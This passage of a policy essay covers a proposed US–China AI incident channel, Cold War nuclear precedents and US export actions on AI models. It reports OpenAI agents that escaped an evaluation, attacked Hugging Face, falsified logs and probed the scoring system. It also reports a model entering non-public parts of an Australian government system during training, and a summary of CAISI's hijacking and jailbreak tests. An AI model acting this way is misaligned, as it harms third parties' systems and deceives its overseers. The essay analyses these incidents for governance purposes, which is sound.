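| July 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | The likely origin, the dates, the computers involved and whether the agents had stopped | How soon the company must tell Washington, and how soon Washington must tell Beijing |
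| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside organizations published reports | A fuller account of the cause | Whether the sender owes a final report, and whether the other side may question it |

The first honest alert could have gone out on July 20, a week after the attack ended. That would have been too late to help anyone block the agents, but the alert could still have explained what had happened. Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to know whether the agents had changed any files.

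OpenAI's engineers would have been the first Americans able to explain the attack. They would have had to tell an American agency, which would have passed the information to whoever operated the channel. An official in Beijing would then have had to alert the Chinese companies at risk. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that it would probably need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

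In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious candidate, but it also studies Chinese models for the government. The Treasury leads the talks and has no apparent expertise in computer emergencies. Each extra office in the chain would add delay, which might not matter in a case like this one but would matter if the agents were still spreading.

The sender would also have to decide how much to put in the first message. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that existing reporting systems collect different information, and that nobody has settled how much explanation an early report should include. The European Commission at first asks only what went wrong and what probably caused it, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. The number of people harmed may also be hard to establish at first.

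Washington could follow the Commission's approach in a first alert to Beijing. It would report that agents from an American developer were probably responsible and give the dates and the computers involved. It would also state how confident it was, because the agents had falsified logs and some of the evidence might therefore be wrong.

In July, Washington could not have given a reliable account of the agents' purpose. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on August 26 that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring system worked. This finding would have helped Beijing distinguish an accident from an attack, but it came 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents.

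Much of what Washington might have hesitated to tell Beijing on July 20 was public by August 26, so an early alert would have given Chinese experts at most a few weeks' advantage in learning about it. Washington could still have left out the name of the model and the exact flaws.

The delay also changes what Beijing should infer from silence. In the earlier power grid example, silence raised China's estimate of a deliberate attack from 0.5 to about 0.82, because an honest Washington would have sent a warning with probability 0.8. But for the first nine days after July 11, an honest Washington would not have known that it had anything to disclose. If the probability of a warning after an accident was therefore 0.1, the same as during an attack, silence would be no evidence and the estimate should stay at 0.5. To interpret silence correctly, Chinese officials would need to know how long American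 companies usually take to trace an incident.

### Which incidents would count

In the other case, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The Australian government reportedly heard about the incident only in September.

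The triggers that experts suggested to VOA differ in which of the two incidents they would cover. Triolo suggested unauthorized access to online systems in either country. That would cover the Hugging Face incident, because the company has its headquarters in New York, but not the one involving an Australian government website. Kyle Chan suggested serious physical or economic harm, which would probably cover neither. Melanie Sisson's trigger includes accidents during AI research and would cover both.

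If the model had entered a Chinese health database instead and Beijing had heard about it three months later, OpenAI's assurance about patient records would have meant little. Chan's standard would not have required Washington to send a warning, yet this is the kind of incident Beijing would be most likely to mistake for espionage. A threshold based only on damage would leave out events that are harmless but easy to misread. The governments could also require a warning for any unauthorized entry into the other government's systems, whatever the harm.

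Warning Beijing about an incident in a third country could expose weaknesses in that country's systems, as a warning about Australia's Medicare portal would have done. Australia would surely expect Washington, its ally, to ask first. But waiting for permission could be dangerous if the same agents might attack Chinese computers next. It is not publicly known whether the affected country would have a veto.

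Both incidents happened during tests or training, so a channel that covered only released models would have missed them. They also complicate Bessent's wish to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, because agents can escape during a test if the laboratory does not contain them properly. The two governments might usefully exchange containment methods first.

Christopher LaRoche argued in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning. Beijing could block the computers named in an alert, which few Americans would mind, but it could also cut its connections to American cloud services, which Washington might consider hostile. A short list of expected responses would reduce the chance that a warning about one incident causes another.

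*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* identifies incident reporting and cross-border exercises as relatively weak areas of AI governance. The Hugging Face attack would make a good first exercise for the channel because neither government would have to reveal anything new. Officials could replay the events of July in real time and measure how long a warning takes to reach someone in Beijing who could act on it.

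## Cold War offers made while seeking superiority

The United States offered to reduce nuclear dangers several times during the Cold War and just after it, usually while it was ahead of the Soviet Union or trying to get ahead. In 1946 it proposed to give up the atomic bomb. It described the locks on its nuclear weapons in 1962, agreed to a direct line to Moscow in 1963 and signed rules for warships in 1972. In 1986 it offered to share a missile shield, and from 1991 it paid to secure Soviet weapons. Moscow refused the 1946 and 1986 offers, which sounded the most generous, and accepted or made use of the rest.

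### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about ten. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onward, and inspect the rest. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge of how to make them.

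On paper this was a major concession, since it would end the American monopoly, but Washington would give up that monopoly only at the end. Before that, Moscow would have to open its uranium deposits to outsiders, abandon its own bomb project, and trust the Americans to acknowledge that the controls were working. Baruch told the commission that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". He was explaining American caution, but the Soviet Union could have made the same argument about abandoning its bomb project.

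Baruch also insisted that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The American report on which he based his plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Like Baruch, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the other side to go first. Five days after Baruch's speech, he proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before working out controls.

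American conduct that summer made the promise harder to believe. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, told President Truman that the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, the continued production of bombs and the search for air bases made it look as if Americans were "only paying lip service to peace at the conference table". Truman later asked Wallace to resign. *Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture* (2012) describes a memo in which Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, considered whether the country should stop making bombs at once. Stopping would have made the offer more believable by giving up a military advantage, but production continued.

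Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, advised Baruch that the bomb should give the United States an advantage in negotiating peace treaties with its former enemies. He opposed any limit on production until the Allies had ratified those treaties and inspections had proved effective. Baruch left the treaty condition out of his plan, but if Soviet leaders had known of it, they would have had reason to expect new demands after they complied.

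In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Stalin's files give little reason to think that a better offer would have worked. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Henry Stimson already suspected that Soviet work had begun, and he questioned how long the United States could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority". When a Soviet scientist warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification, Stalin approved a call for inspections, but probably more to strengthen his case than to reach an agreement.

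The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Some forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined" and conclude that the Truman administration itself had lost hope in international control by mid-1946. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a sincere offer could have achieved.

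### Locks and a direct line

By the early 1960s the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but the United States had several times as many and said so publicly. In October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric claimed that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as Soviet forces could do by striking first.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, so that nobody could arm one without a code. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. Washington had no reason to keep the idea secret for the sake of superiority, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders would endanger Americans however many weapons the United States had.

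The United States gave up little by disclosing the locks, since McNaughton's speech could convey the principle without the circuitry. Soviet officials could not check the American locks and did not need to, because the idea would be just as useful to them if the Americans were lying. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though it is hard to say how much the speech influenced this. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) treats nuclear safety and security as an area where the two rivals cooperated even during the Cold War.

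The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to connect their capitals by teletype. The hotline did not reduce American superiority, and neither side had to reveal its secret encryption methods to use it. The line used a commercial Norwegian encryption machine, and each side made the code tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy.

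Operators sent test messages around the clock, so Moscow always knew whether the hotline worked, but it could not tell from the tests whether a message was true. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to explain that American aircraft were flying toward a damaged US ship, the *Liberty*, and not joining the fighting. Soviet forces nearby could check the message by watching where the aircraft went. The two governments want something similar from the AI incident channel, although an agent inside a computer network is much harder to watch than an aircraft.

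### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other at dangerously close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks soon afterward, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

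Under the agreement, captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They must also use agreed signals to show what they intend to do. The United States gave up only some freedom to harass Soviet ships. The US Navy was much stronger in aircraft carriers and meant to stay so, and the agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build or where they could sail. American negotiators also refused a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances, which would have made it harder to watch Soviet ships.

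Compliance was easy to check because a Soviet captain could see where the American guns were pointing. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints, and these meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 damaged most other cooperation. Moscow could also answer a breach by harassing American ships again.

Moscow's slow reply makes the case harder to interpret. Between the American proposal and the signing, the Soviet Union nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles and expanded its own fleet. It may have accepted the proposal because the rules were harmless, because it now felt more secure, or because it had more ships to lose.

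### Sharing a missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan announced a research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to stop nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders worried that a country with a working shield could strike first and then block its victim's remaining missiles. When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, he tried to answer that fear by offering to share the shield.

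According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for October 11, Reagan was ready to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defense as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. "We are not building it for superiority," he told Gorbachev. "We want all to have it."

Gorbachev replied that he could not take Reagan seriously. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Sharing the products of its high technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and that would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that the president knew what the project contained.

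Gorbachev judged the promise by existing American trade restrictions. A government that would not provide even a milk factory was unlikely to share its most advanced weapon, however sincere its president might be. Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning to any American promise to share the benefits of advanced AI later, since Washington already restricts exports of AI chips to China.

The promise also committed Reagan to little, since there was no shield to share and he would leave office in January 1989. Suppose Gorbachev had thought there was a two-thirds chance of each of three things: that later presidents would honor the promise, that Congress would let them, and that the shared version would be as good as the American one. If these were independent, he would have put the chance of getting a useful shield at only about 0.3.

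Gorbachev asked for a commitment that Moscow could check more easily. He proposed that for ten years, while both sides destroyed their strategic weapons, neither would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses, and each would keep its research on space defenses inside the laboratory. A test in space would have been hard to hide. Reagan would also have had to accept slower progress on the program.

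In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), which comes from a Russian publication, Gorbachev says he could sign an agreement in two minutes if it confined SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan replies that his critics would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people about SDI. In Fearon's terms, Reagan had tied his hands, because the pledge made it believable that he would keep the program but also stopped him from offering the restraint that might have reassured Moscow. Gorbachev says that people in Moscow would likewise call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space while both countries disarmed.

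Gorbachev's view of the danger is not entirely clear. On the first day he told Reagan that SDI was of no military concern because the Soviet Union would respond differently. After the talks failed, he said the administration was trying to use SDI to gain military superiority, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. He may have been bluffing on the first day or angry after the last, but either way he wanted a stronger assurance than Reagan's word.

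Reagan also brought up 1946, when, he said, the United States could have dictated to the whole world but instead offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control. He regarded this offer, the Baruch Plan, as proof of American restraint. Soviet officials had seen it as a way for the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly, so it could hardly give Washington a reputation for restraint in Moscow.

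### Paying to secure Soviet weapons

After the failed coup of August 1991, nobody could be sure who would control about 30,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. That November, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget to help transport, store and destroy the weapons.

The United States was now far ahead in almost every respect, and some officials wanted to keep it that way. The first objective in a draft Pentagon planning document, leaked in March 1992, was to prevent a new rival on the scale of the Soviet Union. The White House had the draft rewritten, but Russian officials could read about the original in the newspapers. They still accepted the American help, and over the next two decades the program helped deactivate more than 7,000 warheads.

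The aid cost the United States a tiny part of its defense budget, and most of the benefit went to Americans, who were safer if nobody stole a warhead. Moscow could easily verify that the promised equipment and money had arrived. It was harder for the Americans to confirm that Russia used the aid as agreed, and Russian officials kept them away from some of the most sensitive sites.

The law also required the president to certify that a recipient was committed to, among other things, respecting human rights and giving up military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs. Pauly thinks entangled demands like these make assurances hard to believe, but a nearly bankrupt Russia did not refuse the money over them. In 2013, when Russia was richer and relations were worse, it let the original agreement expire, and it ended most of the remaining cooperation soon afterward.

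### How well the pattern holds

The cases suggest that a rival accepts measures that are narrow, reciprocal and observable, but refuses those that depend on future American generosity. The table compares the cases and adds the nuclear risk reduction centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notices of missile launches and similar events. Reagan and Gorbachev also discussed these centers at Reykjavik.

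| Offer | What Moscow would lose if Washington broke its word | What Moscow could check | Moscow's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Years of work on its own bomb | Little before the final stage | Refused |
| Lock disclosure, 1962 | Nothing | Nothing, and it did not need to | Later fitted its own locks |
| Hotline, 1963 | Little, unless it believed a false message | Whether the line worked | Accepted |
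| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Some safety for its ships | The conduct of American captains | Accepted |
| Shared missile shield, 1986 | Much of its ability to retaliate | Nothing for about ten years | Refused |
| Risk reduction centers, 1987 | Very little | Whether notices came and matched events | Accepted |
| Nunn–Lugar, from 1991 | Some secrecy at its weapons sites | Deliveries of money and equipment | Accepted until 2013 |

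The centers provide the best comparison because Gorbachev faced the same president and the same missile program when he considered both offers. On the afternoon that he dismissed the sharing offer, Reagan noted good progress on the centers and urged him to sign an agreement on his next visit to the United States. Their foreign ministers signed it in September 1987. Since Gorbachev accepted one offer and refused the other, general distrust of Washington cannot explain the refusal.

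The earlier threshold for trust, L / (L + G), where L is the loss from being cheated and G is the gain from mutual restraint, helps explain why Moscow accepted the hotline but not the Baruch Plan. If being left halfway through the Baruch Plan was four times as bad as the finished plan was good, Moscow needed to be 80% sure that Washington would keep its word. If the loss from a misused hotline was a tenth of the gain, it needed to be only about 9% sure. Accepting the hotline therefore showed very little about whether Soviet leaders believed in American goodwill.

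Two cases fit the pattern poorly. Nunn–Lugar was not reciprocal, since Americans did not open their own warhead stores in return, and it depended on Congress continuing to fund it. Moscow could accept because it received the aid in installments and could stop cooperating whenever the aid stopped. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was not narrow. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,800 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, while SDI continued. James Graham Wilson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, credits the Reykjavik meeting with moving the negotiations forward.

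Gorbachev at first refused to separate the missiles from SDI. He dropped the link in early 1987, and Reagan later offered to negotiate a period when neither side would deploy defenses beyond those the ABM Treaty allowed, according to a record from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Inspectors under the missile treaty could watch the missiles being destroyed. A large concession was therefore possible while the United States pursued a technological advantage, provided each side could verify the other's compliance. Whether Moscow could check compliance, and how much it stood to lose from cheating, seem to have mattered more than whether an offer was narrow.

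The sample is small, and Stalin's refusal is weaker evidence than Gorbachev's. Stalin would probably have refused any plan that stopped him from building a bomb, whereas Gorbachev gave a specific reason for disbelieving Reagan and named the terms on which he would sign.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear weapons are easier to count than AI models. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards, and INF inspectors could watch workers cut up missiles. An AI model is a set of files that an engineer can copy without a foreign government noticing. Zaidi and Dafoe include this difficulty in their list of ways nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI. It matters most for agreements that require counting, as the INF Treaty did. The hotline and the naval rules did not, and a promise to send warnings about AI accidents would not either.

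Governments also owned the bombs, so Kennedy could order locks for American weapons, and an admiral could discipline a captain who broke the rules at sea. Private companies build the most advanced American AI models, so a president would probably need new laws to keep a promise to Beijing about how those companies would behave. But private ownership can make a breach easier to see. During the Cold War, both governments kept details of nuclear accidents secret for decades, while Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days.

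In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were near parity in long-range missiles, and each could already destroy the other after absorbing an attack. Extra weapons added little to their security, so restraint carried little risk. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further AI advances stop adding much strategic value, so a country that is six months behind may fear that the gap will decide everything. Smaller measures did not require parity, since Moscow accepted the hotline when it was well behind. However, the two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until the gap had almost closed, and a limit on frontier models might have to wait until the gap in AI is similarly narrow.

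The hotline followed the Cuban crisis, the naval rules followed collisions at sea, and Nunn–Lugar followed the coup of 1991. Each of these events had frightened both governments. The attack on Hugging Face came about ten weeks before the agreement on the incident channel, but the attackers were another American company's agents. No publicly known AI accident has brought the United States and China close to a conflict.

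## What would keep a limited offer from being misused or withdrawn

A test or an access rule that protects people can also hurt Chinese companies. Unlike a hotline, which has almost no use beyond carrying messages, most measures in a carve-out on AI would have this problem. American officials could use such a measure for commercial or military advantage after China accepted it, and a president could cancel it once China relied on it. Three American actions since September 2025 show how hard it can be to tell protective measures from attempts to gain an advantage.

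### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed many Americans that January. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gives the main results:

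- The best American model did better on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had planted. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
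- The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking result is a good security reason for the exercise, because anyone who lets an AI agent read their email should know how easily a stranger can take it over. Chinese users of DeepSeek need that information as much as Americans do.

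The way the evaluation was presented supports the containment reading. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He also credited the AI Action Plan for the evaluation. The release listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, though low adoption is not a safety flaw. MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that when a reporter asked about DeepSeek in February 2025, Guo Jiakun had already objected to stretching national security too far and to drawing ideological lines, so the evaluation's count of Party narratives was unlikely to change his mind.

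The testing may well have been fair. NIST reports that CAISI later found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, but more cost-efficient than the most cost-competitive American reference model on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026 CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models (NIST, 2026). An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese products had no reason to publish either favorable finding. Yet CAISI also gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score", which measures censorship, not a catastrophic risk. The score is the share of Party talking points the model agreed with, which NIST puts at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English.

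A simple remedy would be for CAISI to publish a separate report on its tests for dangers that both countries fear, leaving out prices, market shares, ideology and quotations from the Commerce Secretary. Chinese engineers could then use the results without endorsing that other material.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere, including its own employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted American partners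 use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the order. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that he lifted it after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

The government had a plausible security reason. It had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and the underlying model could find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploited them. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one unnamed source who said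 officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

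Wang and Zhang (2026), in the China Daily opinion article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, interpreted the order as containment, comparing it to Cold War tactics and describing Washington's "tightening grip" on advanced AI. But the order is an odd way to contain China, because Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products there. It mainly hurt Americans, Canadians, Europeans and others who had been using the models legally. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought the order might give Chinese open-source models a big boost.

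A government seeking only dominance would be unlikely to take its country's best model off the world market for over two weeks. The order is therefore a costly signal, and better evidence that American officials feared the technology than anything they said in the talks. A Chinese analyst could object that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. David Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected, but the dispute still weakens the evidence.

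The order is more worrying as a precedent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model for national security. The next letter could name only China. It could also stop safety work. Britain's AI institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and under the order's terms its British staff would have needed a license to continue.

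### The copying accusations

American companies complained about distillation before their government did. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The White House took up the complaint on April 23 in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

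Kratsios's security complaint, as ASIS International reports it, was that copying lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. The danger is real if a copied model can still write attack code but no longer refuses to, especially if anyone can download it. A carve-out should cover this complaint but not his other two, that cheap copies would undermine the American market and that copying removed the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

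In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry denied the copying and defended the practice, calling the accusations "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere" and saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Associated Press (2026) reported that in September the ministry accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry and promised countermeasures if distillation became a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Researchers at Fudan University described the memorandum as part of "a new round of technology controls".

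The evidence is awkward for both governments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry, with official encouragement, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. That makes the ministry's denial hard to believe. But distillation is not in itself illegal, and it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* adds that Chinese models have undercut American ones on price for two years, and that an advisory blaming theft for the low prices also helps American sellers.

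Whatever the motive, action against copying slows Chinese companies. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Kyle Chan told VOA that measures against distillation would hurt some Chinese companies sooner than the November chip rule, because distilled data matters most for updates between major models. Moonshot expects the chip limits to matter more later. It usually releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects gaps of 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

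Some Americans would like to combine the two measures. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank memo, calls for further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. If Washington combined them, Beijing would have a reason to treat every complaint about stripped safeguards as an argument for more chip controls.

A narrower approach might find some Chinese support. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no commitments. The two governments could start with a rule against fraudulent accounts, which are easier to define than improper distillation, and apply it to American companies as well.

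The June order ended when the company agreed to deal with the danger. A carve-out could include a similar condition, which chip controls lack. If Washington said in advance what a safety restriction was for and what would end it, Beijing could later check whether officials had kept it in force for some other purpose.

### What an American promise binds

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. He needed no vote and gave no notice. An incident channel would depend on a similar reporting duty.

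Regulators' assurances can be weaker still. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that using software remotely was not an export, and companies relied on this for years. In its June letter to Anthropic, the department took the opposite view while the three opinions were still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers. Even an approval can be reversed quickly. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had agreed to Fable's release before banning it three days later.

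A promise to China could take any of several legal forms:

| Form | Who must agree | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | Another order, on the same day if the president likes |
| Political commitment, such as a summit statement | The president | Nobody in law | The president stops keeping it |
| Executive agreement made on the president's own authority | The president and the foreign government | The United States under international law, and to some extent its agencies | A president withdraws, usually after giving notice |
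| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Agencies and companies, and the president in carrying it out | Congress repeals it, though a president may enforce it feebly |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | The United States under international law; some treaties also work as domestic law | In practice, a president can withdraw without asking Congress |

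The September agreement on an incident channel appears to be a political commitment, since each government published its own version and neither mentioned a signed text. An executive agreement would be firmer, but a later president could still withdraw from it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so another president could reconsider a promise made at the end of 2026 only about two years later.

A treaty would not prevent withdrawal. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, although Gorbachev had once risked the failure of a summit to keep both countries in it. Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which never went to the Senate for approval, have outlasted both treaties. They restrict very little, so no president has had much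 reason to end them.

For a carve-out, the best combination is probably an executive agreement with China and a domestic statute. The agreement would set out the two governments' obligations to each other. The statute would require American companies to report incidents, and that duty would continue under a new president. Beijing would have to accept that no legal form can make an American commitment permanent. The United States faces the same problem with China, where no independent court or legislature could make Xi keep his commitments.

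### Six offers Washington could make

A non-use pledge would cover the most obvious way to abuse the incident channel. In the earlier example of an escaped model, a warning spared the sender a loss of 5 but caused a loss of 2 through embarrassment and lost secrets. Suppose the model belongs to a Chinese company, and Beijing would lose another 10 if Washington used the warning to put sanctions on that company. Beijing should send the warning only if it thinks the chance of sanctions is below 0.3. The pledge can work without being fully believable, as long as it brings Beijing's estimate below 0.3.

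Beijing has reason to start with a high estimate of the risk of misuse. Bessent leads the AI talks, his department administers sanctions, and on July 23 he wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, would be "on the table" for firms whose copying crossed into theft. A Chinese warning about a runaway model might well reveal that its developer had distilled an American one. Officials who read the warning could not forget it, so a promise alone not to use it for sanctions would be easy to make and to break in secret.

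Washington could strengthen the offer by having a separate office receive the warnings and by requiring sanctions officials to show that their evidence came from elsewhere. American aviation works roughly this way: pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and the regulator does not use the reports to punish them, except when they involve crimes or accidents. Washington could also promise to put no new sanctions on the reporting company for a year, except on grounds it had already published, and Beijing could check that promise. The protection would have to cover only the reported incident, or a company might report something trivial to gain a year's immunity.

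Congress may be moving the other way. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of those responsible for extracting American models and authorize sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Unless the bill exempted the channel, it could require officials to use information the president had promised to ignore.

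Moving the AI talks out of the trade channel would protect them from disputes over tariffs or rare earths. The May summit produced separate boards for trade and investment, according to DigiChina, so a separate body for AI risk would not be unusual. Washington would lose little except the chance to trade safety for commercial concessions. Beijing would see the change at once, but any president could reverse it. The new body might also have less access to Trump than Bessent does, and the diplomats who ran the 2024 talks did not secure a second session. It may be better to keep Bessent and He as senior sponsors and give the regular work to technical officials who do not handle trade.

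Exempting safety tools and research from export controls could change almost nothing, because American rules already don't restrict most published research. The exemption would matter more if it covered unpublished software for supervising models, or let named foreign researchers test controlled models without a license. A government seeking only dominance would give something up by offering this broader exemption, since better tools for controlling AI also make better products. Paul Triolo suggested in DigiChina's forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. Giving Chinese hospitals or power companies access to Mythos would be a striking gesture, but no American government is likely to make it. Washington could instead use Mythos to find flaws in software that both countries run and send China the fixes. Washington could not withdraw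 a fix once it was installed, whereas the Commerce Department could cancel an exemption with another letter.

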